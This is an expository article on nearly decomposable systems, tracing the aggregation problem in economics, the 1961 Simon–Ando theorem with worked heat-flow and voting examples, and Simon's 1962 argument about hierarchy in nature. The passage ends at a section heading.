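# Nearly Decomposable Systems and the Idea That Locality Makes Abstraction Possible

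## The problem before 1961: when may many variables be replaced by a few?

A nearly decomposable system has parts that fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak but nonzero interactions between groups. The economists Albert Ando and Herbert Simon formulated the idea mathematically in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). Simon discussed its bearing on complex systems in general in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962).

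Before 1961, people who studied systems with very many parts already faced the question of when they could replace most of the variables with a few summaries. A room contains an enormous number of air molecules, yet one temperature is enough to estimate how long a heater must run. Similarly, a forecaster may use one price index for an industry with thousands of firms, each with its own prices. A number that summarizes the state of a whole group is called an aggregate variable. It leaves out nearly everything about the group, and the omitted details may matter. For example, an evenly warm room can have the same mean temperature as a room with a stove at one end and an open window at the other, but the two will behave quite differently over the next few minutes.

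### The aggregation problem in economics

Economists met the difficulty whenever they moved from households and firms to a whole economy. Van Daal and Merkies (1985), in *The Problem of Aggregation of Individual Economic Relations*, state it as follows. For each of $J$ individuals, some quantity $y_j$ (say, consumption) depends on several others (say, income and prices):

$$y_j = f_j(x_{j1}, \dots, x_{jM}).$$

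Are there aggregates $y, x_1, \dots, x_M$, each computed from the individual values, and a single function $F$, such that $y = F(x_1, \dots, x_M)$ whatever the individual values are? If so, someone who knows only $x_1, \dots, x_M$ can predict total consumption as well as someone who knows every household.

For about a century economists mostly passed over the question. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot wrote the yearly demand for a good as a function of its price. He argued that this function would become smooth as the number of buyers grew, because their needs, fortunes and whims vary. Van Daal and Merkies find this hardly convincing. If almost everyone buys less when the price rises, the jumps in individual demand go the same way and may reinforce one another. Léon Walras later added up individual demand functions without comment. Vilfredo Pareto, who continued Walras's work, refused to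 do so, also without comment, and so needed a separate set of equations for every person. In 1928 Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas treated the entire American economy from 1899 to 1922 as one profit-maximising firm, and found that indices of output $P$, labour $L$ and capital $C$ lay close to the curve $P = 1.015\,L^{3/4}C^{1/4}$. This close fit does not explain why many different firms together should behave like one.

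Lawrence Klein put the problem in explicit mathematical form in 1946. He wanted aggregates of output, labour and capital that obeyed a production function of their own, and he also wanted the economy as a whole to follow the same rules of profit maximisation as a single firm. These requirements limited which aggregates he could use. For firms of the type that Cobb and Douglas had assumed, the aggregates were geometric averages instead of totals. Shou Shan Pu called such constructions "monsters" without economic meaning, and Klein replied that there is nothing sacred about a sum. Kenneth May objected to requiring that the economy follow the same rules as a firm. He thought it rash to decide in advance what the aggregate law of an economy must look like, because Boyle's law, by which the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a given temperature, does not resemble the laws that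 govern the gas particles at all.

In 1948 André Nataf worked out when consistent aggregates exist. Total output cannot be a function of total labour and total capital if a worker produces more in a firm with better machines, because moving the worker there raises output without changing either total. Nataf allowed other aggregates besides totals, and still found that each firm's production function must split into separate terms for output, labour and capital that add up. With output measured on a suitable scale, labour's contribution then cannot depend on the amount of capital. The encyclopedia article *Aggregation* describes these conditions as obviously unrealistic. It also recounts W. M. Gorman's 1953 result for consumers, that one set of preferences can represent a whole population only if, at given prices, an extra pound of income changes spending in the same way whoever receives it,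 rich or poor.

Some groups of variables can be summarized exactly. John Hicks and Wassily Leontief had studied goods whose prices always rise and fall in the same proportion. Income, the other prices and that proportion determine a consumer's total spending on such a group, but not how it is divided among the goods. Rogers (1976), in *Aggregation and Decomposition in Population Projection*, gives the general rule that variables can be merged without error if they always move together. He adds that real systems almost never meet the conditions for perfect aggregation.

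Pu made a more promising suggestion in 1946. Klein's aggregates had to work for every conceivable distribution of labour and capital over firms, including ones that no economy would ever show. Pu instead assumed that competition had already moved labour and capital to where they are equally productive at the margin. For $A$ firms this gives $3A$ equations in $3A + 2$ unknowns, so total labour and total capital determine everything else, including total output. Plain totals are enough because the distribution within the group has settled into a known pattern. But Pu's argument covered only this equilibrium. It did not explain how fast the firms reach it, or what happens if the totals change in the meantime.

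### Independent subsystems and other things equal

Economists simplified systems that change over time in a different way, by cutting the system into pieces and studying one piece alone. Ando and Simon remark that earlier studies dealt with systems that divide into independent subsystems. The everyday version is the clause *ceteris paribus*, "other things the same". Whitaker (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus*, traces its popularity to Alfred Marshall, who imagined the economist locking up disturbing causes that wander about inconveniently in a pound, an enclosure for stray animals. Cournot had already accepted the clause with regret, because he thought a complete solution of an economic system would exceed the powers of mathematical analysis and practical calculation, even if every constant were known.

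The other things do not stay the same. A price change in one market moves prices in other markets, and these in turn affect the first. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, point out that the same problem arises when economists study one country with little regard for the rest of the world. It also arises from the division of science into disciplines, since researchers in each discipline take as given what those in a neighbouring one try to explain. If the variables an analyst holds fixed respond to the variables under study, the results may have little relevance to the real problem.

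The clause also makes theories hard to test. Schlicht (1985), in *Isolation and Aggregation in Economics*, observes that an economist can always blame a failed forecast on some outside change, and that a forecast may come true for the wrong reason. He takes an example from William Stanley Jevons. England grew richer after it adopted free trade, but it was also building railways and burning more coal in the same years.

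Some economists tried to leave nothing out. Walras objected to the study of isolated markets and wrote equations for all markets at once. Schlicht makes the same objection to Walras's theory, because it covers every market but still takes technology and preferences as given, and these change too. The economists of the Cowles Commission, an American research group, built ever more comprehensive statistical models. According to *Introduction*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on the problem of complexity, these predicted no better than very simple models that extrapolate each series from its own past.

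Every analyst draws a boundary somewhere, and the boundary is never exact. Schlicht requires that the fixed quantities change slowly compared with the process under study, and that the process not act back on them significantly. This is sensible, but no one can say how large the error is without putting numbers on "slowly" and "significantly".

### The mathematical tools

A small example is enough to introduce most of the tools. Take a well-insulated house with two rooms, and divide the air of each room into two parcels. The **state** of the house is a list of four temperatures, $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$, with parcels 1 and 2 in the first room and 3 and 4 in the second. Parcels in the same room exchange heat at rate 1 per minute. Through the wall, parcel 1 exchanges heat with parcel 3, and parcel 2 with parcel 4, at the much smaller rate 0.01. A **matrix of interactions** collects these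 rates in a table, in which row $i$ shows how each parcel affects parcel $i$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -1.01 & 1 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 1 & -1.01 & 0 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0 & -1.01 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.01 & 1 & -1.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large entries are in two blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. The **coupling**, ε, is the size of the interactions between groups relative to those within them. Here it is 0.01. If ε were zero, the two rooms would be independent subsystems.

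An **eigenvector** of the matrix is a pattern of temperatures that keeps its shape as it fades, and its **eigenvalue** gives how fast it fades. For instance, a pattern with eigenvalue −2 decays at rate 2 per minute, in proportion to $e^{-2t}$. The **relaxation time** is one divided by the decay rate, which is the time the pattern takes to shrink by a factor of about 2.7. This house has four such patterns, and every possible state is a sum of them.

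| Pattern | Meaning | Decay rate per minute | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | whole house equally warm | 0 | does not decay |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | one room warmer than the other | 0.02 | 50 minutes |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | both rooms uneven, same direction | 2 | 30 seconds |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | both rooms uneven, opposite directions | 2.02 | about 30 seconds |

Two rates are slow and two are fast. The **spectral gap** is the smallest fast rate divided by the largest nonzero slow rate, which here is 2 divided by 0.02, or 100. After three minutes, the unevenness inside the rooms has shrunk to about a quarter of one percent of its initial size, while the difference between the rooms is still 94 percent of its initial size.

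Other systems change by chance, in steps. In a **Markov chain**, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. For example, if at each election party A keeps 90 percent of its voters and loses the rest to party B, while B keeps 80 percent and loses the rest to A, the voters' movements can be described by a Markov chain. The **stationary distribution** is the division of voters that stays the same from one election to the next. Here it is two thirds in A and one third in B, because equal numbers then switch in each direction. The matrix of this chain has eigenvalues 1 and 0.7, so any departure from the stationary division shrinks to 70 percent of its size at each election. Fisher and Ando use a voting matrix of this kind with more parties, and measure the cohesiveness of a set of parties by the largest eigenvalue of the set's block. Some share of each party's voters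 stay with it or move to another party in the set, and the eigenvalue lies between the smallest and largest of these shares.

The last two tools concern information. Two quantities are **conditionally independent** given a third if, for someone who knows the third, learning one of them changes no expectation about the other. Two thermometers in the same room with unrelated errors usually agree, but for a person who already knows the true temperature, one reading is no help in guessing the other. **Mutual information** measures how much two quantities reveal about each other, on average, in bits:

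$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The mutual information between a fair coin toss and an accurate record of it is one bit, and between two unrelated tosses it is zero. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if their mutual information is zero once the third is known.

### Two questions about a summary

*When does a summary predict the system's own future?* Zeigler and Weinberg (1970), in *System Theoretic Analysis of Models*, give an exact condition. Let $\tau$ be the rule that takes each state $s$ to the next, and let $h$ be the summary. There must be a rule $\tau'$ for the summary alone such that

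$$h(\tau(s)) = \tau'(h(s))$$

for every state $s$. Letting the full system move and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and moving the summary.

Zeigler and Weinberg needed the condition for a computer model of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which contains more than 3,000 kinds of molecules. One enzyme in the model turns a substance A into a product B. The enzyme can have zero, one or two molecules of B attached, and these three forms work at different speeds, so the total amount of enzyme does not in general determine how fast B appears. Once the attaching and detaching reach a steady state, the total does determine it, because the concentration of B then fixes the proportions of the three forms. Pu had made the same argument about workers and machines in firms.

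In the house, the natural summary is the mean temperature of each room, $m_1$ and $m_2$. The equations above give $dm_1/dt = 0.01\,(m_2 - m_1)$, which contains only the means, so the summary is exact. This is because the house happens to be symmetric. If only parcels 2 and 3 touched the wall, the heat flow would depend on $x_3 - x_2$, and we could predict later means from current ones only approximately, and only after each room had evened out. The Simon–Ando theorem of 1961 is about this approximate case.

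*When does a summary contain all the information about the system that is available from the rest of the world?* This second question need not involve time. Let $S$ be the full state of the system, $h(S)$ the summary and $W$ everything outside the system. Then $S$ and $W$ must be conditionally independent given $h(S)$, or $I(S; W \mid h(S)) = 0$. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed since 2021, grew out of this question.

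A summary can pass either test and fail the other. The number of molecules in a sealed room never changes, so knowing it now is enough to predict it later, but it doesn't determine the temperature, which a thermometer on the outer wall can measure. A closed box with a lamp on its lid and a hidden clock that switches the lamp on and off shows the opposite failure. A passer-by who glances at the box once can learn only whether the lamp is lit, so "lit" or "unlit" captures everything they can learn about the inside. But that isn't enough to predict whether the lamp will be lit a minute later, which depends on the clock.

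## 1961: the theorem on aggregating variables

Ando and Simon proved that one number per group can be enough to predict the slow behaviour of a system even when no exact summary exists, as long as the links between groups are weak enough. Their example, which Simon used again in 1962, was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones. At first, thermometers in the cubicles give widely varying readings, both within rooms and between them. Several hours later, the readings within each room are nearly equal, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building from then on.

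### Four cubicles in a row

A small version of the building shows how good the approximation is. Put four cubicles in a row, with 1 and 2 in the first room and 3 and 4 in the second. Neighbouring cubicles in the same room exchange heat at rate 1 per minute, and cubicles 2 and 3 exchange heat through the dividing wall at rate ε:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_2 - x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = (x_1 - x_2) + \varepsilon (x_3 - x_2),$$

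with matching equations for cubicles 4 and 3. Cubicles 1 and 4 don't touch the dividing wall, so the shortcut that made the room means exact in the earlier house is gone. The mean of the first room obeys

$$\frac{dm_1}{dt} = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(x_3 - x_2),$$

which still contains individual cubicles. The one-temperature-per-room model simply replaces $x_2$ by $m_1$ and $x_3$ by $m_2$. In that model the difference between the rooms decays at rate ε.

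The exact rates are easy to find, because the building looks the same from both ends. In a pattern of the form $(a, b, b, a)$, no heat crosses the dividing wall, and the decay rates are 0 (if $a = b$) and 2 (if $a = -b$). A pattern of the form $(a, b, -b, -a)$ that decays at rate $r$ must satisfy $ra = a - b$ and $rb = (1 + 2\varepsilon)b - a$. Eliminating $a$ and $b$ gives $r^2 - 2(1+\varepsilon)r + 2\varepsilon = 0$, so the other two rates are

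$$r = 1 + \varepsilon \pm \sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

The smaller of these is the true rate at which the difference between the rooms disappears.

| Coupling ε | Exact slow rate | Predicted slow rate | Prediction too fast by | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 201 |
| 0.1 | 0.0950 | 0.1 | 5% | 21 |
| 1 | 0.586 | 1 | 71% | 3.4 |

For weak coupling the relative error is about half of ε. The prediction is always too fast because the cubicles beside the dividing wall are closer to each other in temperature than the room means are, so less heat flows than predicted. At ε = 0.01 the difference is slight, and the slow pattern is (1, 0.99, −0.99, −1). At ε = 1 the pattern is (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1). Nothing separates the "rooms" any more, and the mean of cubicles 1 and 2 is a poor estimate of the temperature at the boundary.

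An exact summary exists even at ε = 1. The number $x_1 + 0.41x_2 - 0.41x_3 - x_4$ decays at rate 0.586 whatever the starting temperatures, but it mixes all four cubicles and doesn't describe any one part of the building. In *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) object that model reduction in general has this problem, because its summaries usually combine every variable in the system and are hard to interpret. When the coupling is weak, the exact slow summaries are nearly the same as summaries of individual groups.

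### The four stages

Let ε be 0.01, and let the cubicles start at 30, 18, 10 and 14 degrees. The table compares the true temperatures with the predictions of two simple models. The first treats the rooms as completely separate, and the second keeps one temperature per room.

| Time | True temperatures | Separate rooms | One temperature per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 26.2, 21.8, 11.3, 12.7 | 26.2, 21.8, 11.3, 12.7 | 24.0, 12.0 |
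| 3 minutes | 23.9, 23.8, 12.2, 12.1 | 24.0, 24.0, 12.0, 12.0 | 23.8, 12.2 |
| 100 minutes | 20.2, 20.2, 15.8, 15.8 | 24.0, 24.0, 12.0, 12.0 | 20.2, 15.8 |
| 10 hours | 18.0, 18.0, 18.0, 18.0 | 24.0, 24.0, 12.0, 12.0 | 18.0, 18.0 |

Each row falls in one of the four stages that Ando and Simon distinguished. During the *short-run dynamics*, heat moves within the rooms, but hardly any crosses the dividing wall. In the *short-run equilibrium*, the temperature within each room has evened out, and the building seems to be at rest. During the *long-run dynamics*, the temperatures of the rooms slowly converge while each room stays nearly even inside. In the *long-run equilibrium*, the whole building is at 18 degrees.

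Between the third and fifth minutes, the temperatures change by about a tenth of a degree, so an observer who measured the building only then could easily conclude that it had reached its final state. That conclusion would be wrong only because of the weak link, whose effect takes hours to appear.

Ando and Simon describe such a system as a superposition of two simpler ones: a set of independent subsystems, and an aggregate system with one variable per subsystem. They concluded that economists who study one market in isolation may ignore its weak links to other markets. This partly answers the old worry about *ceteris paribus*. Over a short enough period, the other markets don't have time to affect the one being studied. Over a long period they do, but an economist can represent each of them by a single index.

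### The theorem in symbols

Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, restates the theorem for Markov chains in almost the original notation. The state $x(t)$ is a row of probabilities, and each step multiplies it by a matrix $Q$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$:

$$x(t+1) = x(t)\,Q, \qquad Q = Q^* + \varepsilon C, \qquad Q^* = \begin{pmatrix} Q^*_1 & & 0 \\ & \ddots & \\ 0 & & Q^*_N \end{pmatrix}.$$

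$Q^*$ has one block for each of the $N$ groups and zeros everywhere else, so it describes $N$ systems that never affect one another. The matrix $C$ contains the links between groups and the adjustments inside the blocks that keep each row of $Q$ adding up to one. No entry of $C$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so ε sets the strength of the links.

Now choose an accuracy η, as strict as you like. There is then a coupling $\varepsilon_0$ greater than zero, and a time $T$, such that for every ε below $\varepsilon_0$ the following approximations have errors smaller than η. Up to time $T$, the groups behave as if they were separate:

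$$x(t) \approx x(0)\,(Q^*)^t.$$

The group totals $X_1, \dots, X_N$ follow a small matrix $P$ of their own, with one row per group:

$$X(t) \approx X(0)\,P^t.$$

After time $T$, the detail inside each group follows from its total. If $v_I$ is the set of proportions to which group $I$ would settle on its own, then

$$x_I(t) \approx X_I(t)\,v_I.$$

Yu and colleagues state the theorem in roughly this form and note that the approximation for the totals holds at all times, including before $T$.

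The theorem guarantees that, for any accuracy we choose, *some* coupling is weak enough to achieve it. It does not give the accuracy for a system whose coupling we cannot choose. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later derived the accuracy as a function of the coupling and of the properties of the groups.

At time $T$, the separate-rooms model must still be accurate and the one-temperature model must already be accurate. Suppose an error of half a degree is acceptable in the building above. At ε = 0.01, the separate-rooms model stays within half a degree of every cubicle for about eight minutes, and the one-temperature model is this accurate from about 80 seconds on, so $T$ can be any time in between. At ε = 0.1, the separate-rooms model exceeds the acceptable error after about 40 seconds, but the one-temperature model takes about two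 minutes to come within it, so no $T$ meets both conditions. Accepting a larger error or thickening the wall can make such a $T$ possible.

### Why it is true

The proof uses how the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $Q$ change as the coupling shrinks to zero. With one-minute time steps, a pattern with decay rate $r$ has eigenvalue $\lambda = e^{-r}$, so slow patterns have $\lambda$ close to 1. For the building with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.990, 0.135 and 0.134.

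If all the eigenvalues are different, every power of $Q$ splits into one term per pattern:

$$Q^t = Z_1 + \sum_{I=2}^{N} \lambda_I^{\,t} Z_I + \sum_{\text{fast } k} \lambda_k^{\,t} Z_k.$$

Each $Z$ is a matrix built from the eigenvectors of one pattern. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the part of the influence of $i$ on $j$ that comes from this pattern. Only the powers of λ depend on time.

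Without coupling, each group has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, since a group that has reached its own equilibrium stays there. All other eigenvalues are smaller. Because eigenvalues change continuously with the entries of a matrix, a small enough coupling leaves $N$ eigenvalues close to 1 and keeps the others away from it.

Ando and Simon proved two theorems about the eigenvectors, one for the fast patterns and another for the slow ones. For the fast patterns, the matrices $Z_k$ approach those of the separate groups as ε goes to zero, which is why the early behaviour of the coupled system resembles that of the uncoupled one.

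The same argument fails for the slow patterns, because the $N$ eigenvalues of the uncoupled system coincide at 1. In a building with a perfectly insulating dividing wall, the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) never fade, and neither does any mixture of them. Any coupling, however weak, selects two particular mixtures as the slow patterns, (1, 1, 1, 1) and approximately (1, 1, −1, −1), and these do not approach the single-room patterns as ε goes to zero.

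Ando and Simon showed that the mixtures are still flat inside each group, in the following sense. Take a state $i$ in group $I$ and a state $j$ in group $J$. For every slow pattern, the entry of $Z$ is close to

$$\alpha_{IJ}\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the share of $j$ when group $J$ has settled on its own, and $\alpha_{IJ}$ depends only on the two groups and the pattern. The entry does not depend on where in group $I$ the influence started. It depends on the destination only through a proportion that the group would have had anyway. So once the fast patterns have gone, the groups affect each other only through their totals.

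The stages follow from how fast the powers shrink. Courtois defines $T_1$ as the time after which the fast terms are negligible, $T_2$ as the time up to which the slow factors $\lambda_I^{\,t}$ are still close to 1, and $T_3$ as the time after which the slow factors are negligible too. As ε goes to zero, $T_1$ approaches a fixed value set by the interactions within groups, while $T_2$ and $T_3$ grow without limit. When the coupling is weak enough, $T_2$ is therefore much later than $T_1$, and the short-run equilibrium lasts from $T_1$ to $T_2$.

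The four-cubicle building doesn't meet one condition of this proof, because its two rooms are identical and so their fast eigenvalues coincide when ε is zero. As a result, the fast patterns of the coupled building extend over both rooms, however weak the coupling. This does no harm here, because the two patterns decay at rates 2 and 2.01, and both die away long before the difference between these rates becomes noticeable.

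Hartfiel's *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (1996) gives a later proof for Markov chains that describes the powers of $Q$ directly. Row $i$ of $Q^t$ contains the probabilities after $t$ steps for a system that started in state $i$. After a fairly short time, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical, so the starting state within the group no longer matters. Much later, all rows of the matrix agree, and the starting group no longer matters either.

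### Computing the aggregate and rebuilding the detail

In the building every cubicle of a settled room has the same temperature, so a plain mean works. Most systems settle to unequal proportions, and the aggregate has to take these into account. The probability of moving from group $I$ to group $J$ is

$$P_{IJ} = \sum_{i \in I} v_i \sum_{j \in J} q_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is an entry of $Q$. Each state in group $I$ counts in proportion to its share of the settled group.

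Take parties A and B from the earlier voting example, which on their own settle at two thirds and one third of the voters. Add a second bloc of parties C and D, which each lose 20 percent to the other and so settle at one half each. Now let 1 percent of A's voters and 4 percent of B's defect to C at each election, and let 1 percent of the voters of both C and D defect to A. The first bloc as a whole then loses

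$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4\% = 2\%$$

of its voters per election, and the second bloc loses 1 percent. The blocs balance when the first has one third of all voters and the second has two thirds, since equal numbers then cross in each direction. Multiplying by the proportions inside each bloc gives a forecast for all four parties.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the blocs | 22.2% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
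| Exact long-run shares | 24.5% | 10.2% | 33.4% | 31.9% |
| Exact, with a tenth of the defections | 22.5% | 11.0% | 33.3% | 33.2% |

The forecast is the same for both exact rows because reducing all defections by the same factor slows the approach to balance without changing the balance point. The error in A's share falls from more than two percentage points to about a quarter of a point.

Meyer and Wessell write in *Stochastic Data Clustering* (2010) that Simon and Ando proved that the short run completely determines the long-run equilibrium. This is too strong if it means the weak links can be left out. The short run approximately fixes the proportions inside each bloc, but the division of voters between the blocs depends on the defections. If A and B lost voters to C twice as fast, their bloc would end up with a fifth of the electorate instead of a third, although the first few elections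 would look almost the same.

In earlier work, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues had derived an alternative to the settled proportions, an aggregate that minimises the squared error without assuming that the groups have settled. Applied to bloc totals, it weighs the states of a group equally. For the first bloc this gives a loss of 2.5 percent per election and a long-run share of 28.6 percent. The exact share is 34.7 percent, so the Ando–Simon forecast of 33.3 percent is much closer. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, also by Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, reports numerical tests of both weightings on models of evolution. The settled weights did well in some cases where equal weights were badly misleading, but failed for certain other parameters where equal weights were reasonable.

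Ando and Simon pointed out that the procedure can be repeated, because groups may form larger groups with still weaker links between them. The rooms of a building, for example, may form floors separated by thick ceilings. The cubicles in each room even out first, then the rooms on each floor, and finally the floors. At every level the analyst treats the groups as separate until they settle, replaces each with one variable, and moves up. To find the final state of a Markov chain, the analyst then works back down, multiplying the probability of a floor by a room's share of that floor and a cubicle's share of that room. The procedure works only if each level settles well before the next one up begins to change.

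### Decomposable and aggregable

The theorem combines two properties that are easy to confuse. A system is *decomposable* if its groups can be studied separately, and *aggregable* if a smaller set of summary variables follows a law that involves only those variables. In 2004 Shpak and colleagues showed that in a Simon–Ando system the two properties hold over different periods.

With an allowed error of half a degree, the four-cubicle building is decomposable but not aggregable for the first 80 seconds. Each room can be studied alone, but its mean temperature is a poor guide to the temperature in any one cubicle. From then until about the eighth minute, the building has both properties. After that it is no longer decomposable, because the rooms have noticeably changed each other's temperature, but it is still aggregable, because each room can still be described by its mean alone.

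The small matrix predicts the group totals at all times, even early on, when the law it uses for them is wrong, because the totals barely change in that period. At the very start, cubicles 2 and 3 differ by 8 degrees and the room means by 12, so the one-temperature model overstates the heat flow by half. But the flow is so small that the model moves the first room's mean by only 0.06 degrees per minute instead of 0.04, and the cubicles even out before the error can grow.

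Outside Simon–Ando systems, the two properties can occur separately and permanently, so showing that a system's parts are weakly linked doesn't show that each part has a good one-number summary, or vice versa. In the earlier house, symmetry makes the room means an exact summary. If a sheet of foil replaced the wall, the means would still follow their own law, but the rooms could no longer be studied separately. Conversely, two pendulums in different houses are perfectly decomposable, but each pendulum's position is not enough to predict its later position, because its speed also matters.

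### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires linear dynamics, because every step of the proof uses a fixed matrix whose patterns add up. Twice the temperature difference must drive twice the heat flow, and the rates must stay the same as the system changes. Shpak and colleagues met this limit in genetics when they wanted to group the genotypes around each fitness peak, with fast evolution towards the peak and rare crossings to another. A genotype's share of the next generation depends on the population's mean fitness, which depends on all the shares, so the equations are not linear. For organisms with one copy of each gene, they avoided this by counting individuals instead of shares. This doesn't work for organisms with two copies, where the step from parents to gametes is quadratic. Other authors later extended the theorem to some nonlinear systems.

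The theorem assumes that the groups are already known. Meyer and Wessell use it in reverse, to find groups in data. They count how often different clustering methods put each pair of items in the same group, rescale the resulting matrix so that every row and column sums to one, and repeatedly multiply a starting row of probabilities by it. Because of this scaling, items in the same group have nearly equal values during the short-run equilibrium, so items with similar values at that stage probably belong to the same group. The method relies on the matrix being nearly decomposable, but Meyer and Wessell give no threshold for that. Their measure of how separate the groups are is useful only for comparing one division or data set with another.

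The links between groups must be weak in total, not just individually. If a cubicle exchanges heat with its room-mate at rate 1, and with each of 500 cubicles elsewhere at rate 0.01, its outside links add up to 5, five times the link inside. The theorem avoids this case because the number of variables is fixed before ε is chosen. For Markov chains, Courtois accounts for the sum by requiring that, from every state, the total probability of staying in the same group at the next step be close to one. Even then, Yu and colleagues stress that how weak the coupling must be for a given accuracy may depend on every entry of every block. An analyst who knows one group perfectly but the others only vaguely therefore cannot check the condition.

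The theorem requires *fast settling inside every group*. If someone stacks boxes between cubicles 1 and 2 until their rate of exchange falls from 1 to 0.01, the dividing wall is as good as before, but the first room now evens out no faster than the building does, so its mean is no longer a useful summary. The building is still nearly decomposable, but into three groups instead of two: cubicle 1, cubicle 2, and the second room. With many groups, one slow group is enough to rule out a common time $T$, because every group must settle before the links between groups take effect. Yu and colleagues see little reason why uniformly fast settling should arise by itself in large and varied networks. They add that the theorem also requires every element to belong to exactly one group, and that analysts often satisfy these conditions only by splitting, merging or trimming groups that had formed naturally.

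## 1962: from a theorem to a claim about nature

The 1961 theorem applies only to nearly decomposable systems, and its proof doesn't show how common they are. Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity*, which he read to the American Philosophical Society in April 1962, that complex systems in nature are usually nearly decomposable, and he tried to explain why.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are "far from rare" in nature, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are much rarer. He acknowledged that very few of all possible matrices have their large entries in blocks along the diagonal, and that the more accuracy we demand, the fewer qualify.

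Many scientists at the time hoped for a general theory of systems that would apply to physics, biology and society. Levin recalls in *The Architect of Complexity* that the Society for General Systems Research had formally begun only in 1955. Simon liked the goal but suspected that such different systems might have nothing important in common. Levin thinks the similarities Simon went on to find are much more than metaphor.

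### Hierarchies without a boss

Simon calls a system a *hierarchy* if it consists of interrelated subsystems, each of which is a hierarchy in turn, down to some lowest level. Cells form tissues and tissues form organs, so an organ is a hierarchy in this sense even though it has no authority over its cells. Simon reserves "formal hierarchy" for systems in which a boss directs subordinates. The choice of lowest level depends on the purpose. An astronomer may treat a whole star as elementary, while one biologist stops at the cell and another at the amino acids in a protein.

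A system's *span* is the number of subsystems it divides into at a given level. A firm with six departments has a span of six. A diamond has an enormous span because there is no intermediate level between the single carbon atom and the whole crystal. Simon calls such a hierarchy "flat". His definition of hierarchy excludes very little. He even describes a chain molecule such as nylon first as a very flat hierarchy and later as a hierarchy with a span of one.

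In social life, Simon looks for hierarchy in a chart of who talks to whom. The chart shows clusters of dense contact, such as families, which form larger clusters such as villages and tribes. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, written for a computer engineering course at MIT, lists a chart of who knows whom on Earth as a likely counterexample, along with the weather and the World Wide Web. *Complex systems* (2011) adds labour unions and business lobbies. A lobby may influence both a government's policies and the strategy of a healthcare system, so it is not contained in either. This is a problem for the theorem, which requires groups that don't overlap.

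### Bonds, vibrations and departments

Simon's best evidence comes from chemistry. Suppose the parts are the atomic nuclei in some substance, and each entry in a matrix is the strength of the bond between two of them. Covalent bonds, which hold the atoms of a molecule together, typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole. Ionic bonds are generally weaker than covalent bonds but stronger than hydrogen bonds, which attract water molecules to each other and have energies of about 10. The van der Waals forces between molecules are weaker still. If we ignore everything weaker than a covalent bond, the matrix splits into separate blocks, one for each molecule.

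Strong and weak bonds are separated far better than their energy ratio of about ten suggests, because the theorem is about rates, and heat breaks strong bonds exponentially less often than weak ones. A ratio of ten between rates could be too small, since a coupling of 0.1 in the four-cubicle building was too strong for half-degree accuracy. But at room temperature, each additional 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes breaking roughly ten times rarer, so a bond of 80 kilocalories per mole breaks less often than a bond of 10 by a factor of about 1 followed by fifty zeros. In a glass of water, the weak bonds between molecules break and re-form all the time while the molecules themselves stay intact.

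Simon also compares vibration frequencies, which are higher in smaller systems. He gives them as wave numbers, the number of waves per centimetre, which are proportional to frequency. Vibrations of whole molecules reach about $10^3$, those of the electrons in atoms begin at about $10^4$, and those of the surface of an atomic nucleus lie between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$.

That trend alone would not be enough. Half a violin string vibrates twice as fast as the whole string, although no weak link divides the halves. Near decomposability requires gaps between the fast frequencies and the slow ones. Simon's figures do show gaps, and the one between molecules and nuclei is huge. They still don't fit the theorem exactly, because the fast temperature patterns in a building die away, whereas an undisturbed vibration continues. The vibration has little effect on the slow motion because it averages out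 over the slow motion's much longer timescale.

Physicists already relied on this separation. Simon mentions the thermodynamics of irreversible processes, which assumes that a material is in equilibrium at every small spot but not as a whole. The building is in the same state once the temperature has evened out within each room but not between rooms.

His evidence about society is thinner. The price of a good, he writes, depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few other goods and on a few totals, such as the average price level. The main flows of raw materials and half-finished goods therefore show up as blocks in a table of what industries buy from one another. But he makes an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. This exception is serious because household spending can connect two industries even if neither buys from the other. In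 the building example, the equivalent would be a metal duct that ran through every cubicle and exchanged heat with each as fast as cubicles in the same room do. Heat could then bypass the walls between rooms, and they would hardly matter.

Simon observes that most employees in an organisation deal regularly with only a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues, so department boundaries work like the walls of the building. He thinks contacts between executives are probably longer and less frequent at higher levels, and he cites the general belief that executives higher up plan further ahead. He gives no measurements for either claim.

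### Why the outer links are weak

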